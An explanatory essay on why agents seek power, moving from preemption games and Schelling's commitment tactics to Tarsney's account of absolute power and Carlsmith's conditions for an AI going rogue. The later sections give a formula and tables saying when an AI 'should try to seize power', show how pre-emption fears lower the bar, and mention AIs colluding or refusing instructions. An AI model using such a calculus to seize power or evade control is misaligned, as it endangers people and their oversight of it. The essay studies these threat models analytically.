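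The price changes only once in the factory example, but Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, study two firms in a market where demand keeps changing. Each can pay 100 to enter, and the price is higher while only one firm is selling. With their figures, a firm that would never have a rival should wait until an index of demand reaches about 8.2. When there are two firms, one enters at 6.26 and the other waits until 12.32. The first firm can't wait past 6.26, because above that point entering first is worth more than entering second, so its rival would enter. At 6.26, the opportunity is worth about 16 to each firm, compared with about 41 to a firm that would never have a rival.

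Two firms can also enter at the same time by mistake. If the index is already at 8 when the firms first meet, entering first is worth 39, entering second is worth 28, and entering together is worth only 14 each. Huisman and colleagues show that each firm should enter with a probability of 45 percent, and try again if neither does. They enter together nearly 30 percent of the time, and on average each does no better than if it had entered second.

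Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, concluded that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting and leads firms to invest when a project is barely profitable. But Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, pointed out that the firms in this equilibrium don't react when another firm changes its plan. If they could react, any of them could invest sooner and take the others' opportunities. Back and Paulsen found an equilibrium for firms that do react, in which the option to wait is worth nothing.

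*Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) showed that competition doesn't have to destroy the value of waiting. If each firm expects its rival to respond to any extra investment by investing more too, neither gains by rushing. How much of the value survives depends on how strongly the firms respond to each other.

People rush when they have rivals. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, had 72 students decide when to make an investment whose value moved at random. When students had the opportunity to themselves, they invested at a median value of about 80 in one version of the game and 87 in another. When three students competed and the first to invest took everything, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions.

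A rival therefore gives an agent reason to use its options early, and using them can take away the rival's options. Huisman and colleagues give the example of a shop site that is available to a firm only until a competitor opens there. But the firms are in conflict because they both want the same site. A firm that wanted a different one could keep its options open without affecting anyone.

### Gaining an advantage by giving up options

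An agent can also gain power over another by having fewer options. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying, so he would refuse, and a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

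To put numbers on both sides, suppose the house is worth $14,000 to the seller, who could make a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000. If neither is committed, they meet halfway at $17,500. Each cell gives the buyer's gain and then the seller's:

| | Seller uncommitted | Seller committed to $19,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uncommitted | $2,500, $3,500 | $1,000, $5,000 |
| Buyer committed to $16,000 or less | $4,000, $2,000 | $0, $0 |

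If the seller is uncommitted, the buyer gains $1,500 by making one of his own options worse. He never pays the forfeit. But if both have committed, there is no sale, so he should make the bet only if he thinks the seller is less than 60 percent likely to be committed.

The seller also has to know about the bet and be unable to undo it. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Without such a loophole, Schelling writes, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and an agent may do better without that freedom.

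This is consistent with Tarsney's proofs, because being able to make the bet is itself an option, and having it makes the buyer better off. But the buyer gains an advantage by giving up another option, so someone who expected a power-seeking agent to keep every option would misjudge the buyer. An AI system that wanted to win a dispute with people might also commit itself irrevocably to a course of action, much as Omohundro's agent did by adopting a desire for revenge.

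### When one agent's power reduces another's

Tarsney's account of power allows several agents to have it at once. His example is a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if anyone suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each friend can get any pizza on the menu, so each has absolute power over the order, and one friend's having this power doesn't reduce the others' power.

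But when people want different pizzas and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting anchovies only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power in such cases must be at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. He leaves open exactly when an agent has reason to disempower others.

People who want different things can avoid a struggle by agreeing on who gets to decide. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) illustrates this with two people who each decide whether to claim a valuable object. Someone who claims it alone gets 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. When both expect the first person to claim it, the second does best to defer, since claiming would lose her 1. It would be just as stable for both to expect the second person to claim it. Myerson treats ownership as a shared expectation of this kind.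 If they have no such expectation and behave alike, each claims the object 99 percent of the time, so they nearly always fight, and both average zero.

An owner in this game can keep the object without weakening the other person, but the game doesn't allow anyone to win the fight. If the other person had a chance w of winning it and taking the object, claiming would be worth 99w − 1 to her, so she should claim it if her chance was above about 1 percent. To deter someone who would win half the time, a fight would have to lower that person's payoff by more than 49.5. Property rights that work well between equals may therefore do little to restrain a much stronger agent, unless breaking them would harm it a great deal.

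Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty absolute power. No expected utility maximiser could do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, so he expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up too much to try. The hard-to-please agent in his earlier example could get an expected utility of at most 0.6 from the limited kinds of control available. Absolute power would give it 1, so if failure would give it 0, it should accept up to a 40 percent risk of failure in seeking absolute power. The easily pleased agent could already get 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, so it should accept no risk.

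Two agents that want different outcomes can't both have absolute power, which is the clearest reason an agent that wants to keep its own options open might also want to reduce other people's. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting how agents will behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything close to absolute power. There, pursuing power is usually risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

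### Seizing power compared with the best alternative

Carlsmith argued in February 2025 that people too often leave instrumental convergence vague, and said that his own earlier work had done so too. He sets out three kinds of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful ways that its designers did not intend:

- The AI must make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve going rogue.
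- It must care about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to steal extra computing power.
- Going rogue must be better, by its own standards, than the best thing it could do otherwise.

Carlsmith thinks AI companies are likely to meet the first two conditions, or come close, because useful assistants need most of these abilities. He is much less sure about the third. To explain it, he imagines an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of success, and if she succeeds she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. For an AI, the same considerations fit into one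 comparison. It should try to seize power when

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > N.

Here p is the chance of success, A is how much the AI values what it would have after succeeding, I is how much it minds what it must do to get there, F is the value of a failed attempt, and N is the value of its best harmless alternative. The table applies this to two AIs that differ only in their chance of success:

| | AI with strong rivals | AI far stronger than everyone else |
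|---|---|---|
| Best harmless alternative, N | 60 | 60 |
| Result of success, A | 100 | 100 |
| Objection to the means, I | 10 | 10 |
| Failed attempt, F | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success, p | 50% | 95% |
| Expected value of trying | 45 | 85.5 |
| Better choice | Harmless alternative | Seize power |

With these values, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 60/90, or 67 percent. That threshold is sensitive to the other numbers:

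| Change | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Best harmless alternative is worth 10 instead of 60 | 11% |
| Failed attempt is worth −100 instead of 0 | 84% |
| Objection to the means is 50 instead of 10 | Never worth trying |

A also has to be the value of the world the AI would actually get. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith notes that someone might like to be given a flourishing kingdom but not want it if they could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed allies would have to share what it won, which lowers A further.

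Carlsmith argues that developers can work on all of these numbers at once. Societies prevent crime partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and he thinks AI safety can combine both approaches too. Neither has to be perfect if together they make the harmless alternative better.

### How good the odds would be

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI catastrophe avoids most of this arithmetic by assuming an AI that can take over the world very easily and in many ways. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so it can ignore the consequences of failure. It can also look for a method that it doesn't object to, which brings I close to zero. The AI then only has to compare A with N, and even a slight use for extra power would make A greater. If the AI is less certain to succeed, or has only a few methods to choose from, the other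 numbers matter again.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he thinks people may be able to prevent this, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist. Some would improve security and monitor the new system, and others would belong to competing developers.

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay was more pessimistic about N. They expected such an AI to share almost none of people's values and to place a value "very close to zero" on any harmless future that people could offer. If so, the AI should still try even if its odds are quite poor, as in the second row of the table above.

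Another reader argued that even very capable AIs would lose a lot by attempting a violent takeover. War is wasteful, and both people and other AIs would resist, since most of those AIs would also lose from a takeover. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and legally buy an enormous number of them. The reader added that if agents with different values always had reason to attack each other, people would attack each other far more often than they do.

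Someone replied that these costs just mean takeover would be hard, which the classic argument denies. The reader answered that something can be easy and still not be worth doing. Under the formula, if legal trade raised N to 90, even the AI with a 95 percent chance of success should choose to trade. But trade would be worth that much only if people gave AIs secure property rights and the AIs expected to keep them. People's restraint in human society is also better evidence about AIs with strong rivals than about an AI with none, because no person has a 95 percent chance of defeating everyone else.

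The law also would not stop an AI from gaining power legally. The critic imagined AIs that spread a new ideology, or that lobbied politicians to allow factories whose waste heat would eventually boil the oceans. The defender of trade conceded that the argument did not cover cases where control passes to AIs peacefully and lawfully.

A world with many strong AIs adds the danger of pre-emption. Rivals reduce an AI's chance of success, but they can also reduce the value of waiting. Suppose the first AI in the comparison above, which has an even chance of success, fears that if it waits, another AI will seize control and leave it with nothing. If it thinks the chance of that is above 25 percent, its harmless alternative is worth less than 45, and it should try to seize power first.

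Carlsmith also warns that if people rely on some AIs to restrain others, the AIs might join forces, or each might stop taking instructions. In Steg's model, firms that respond to each other's investments can be patient, and AIs that could retaliate against one another might be patient too. But that would protect people only if some of those AIs were willing to retaliate on people's behalf.
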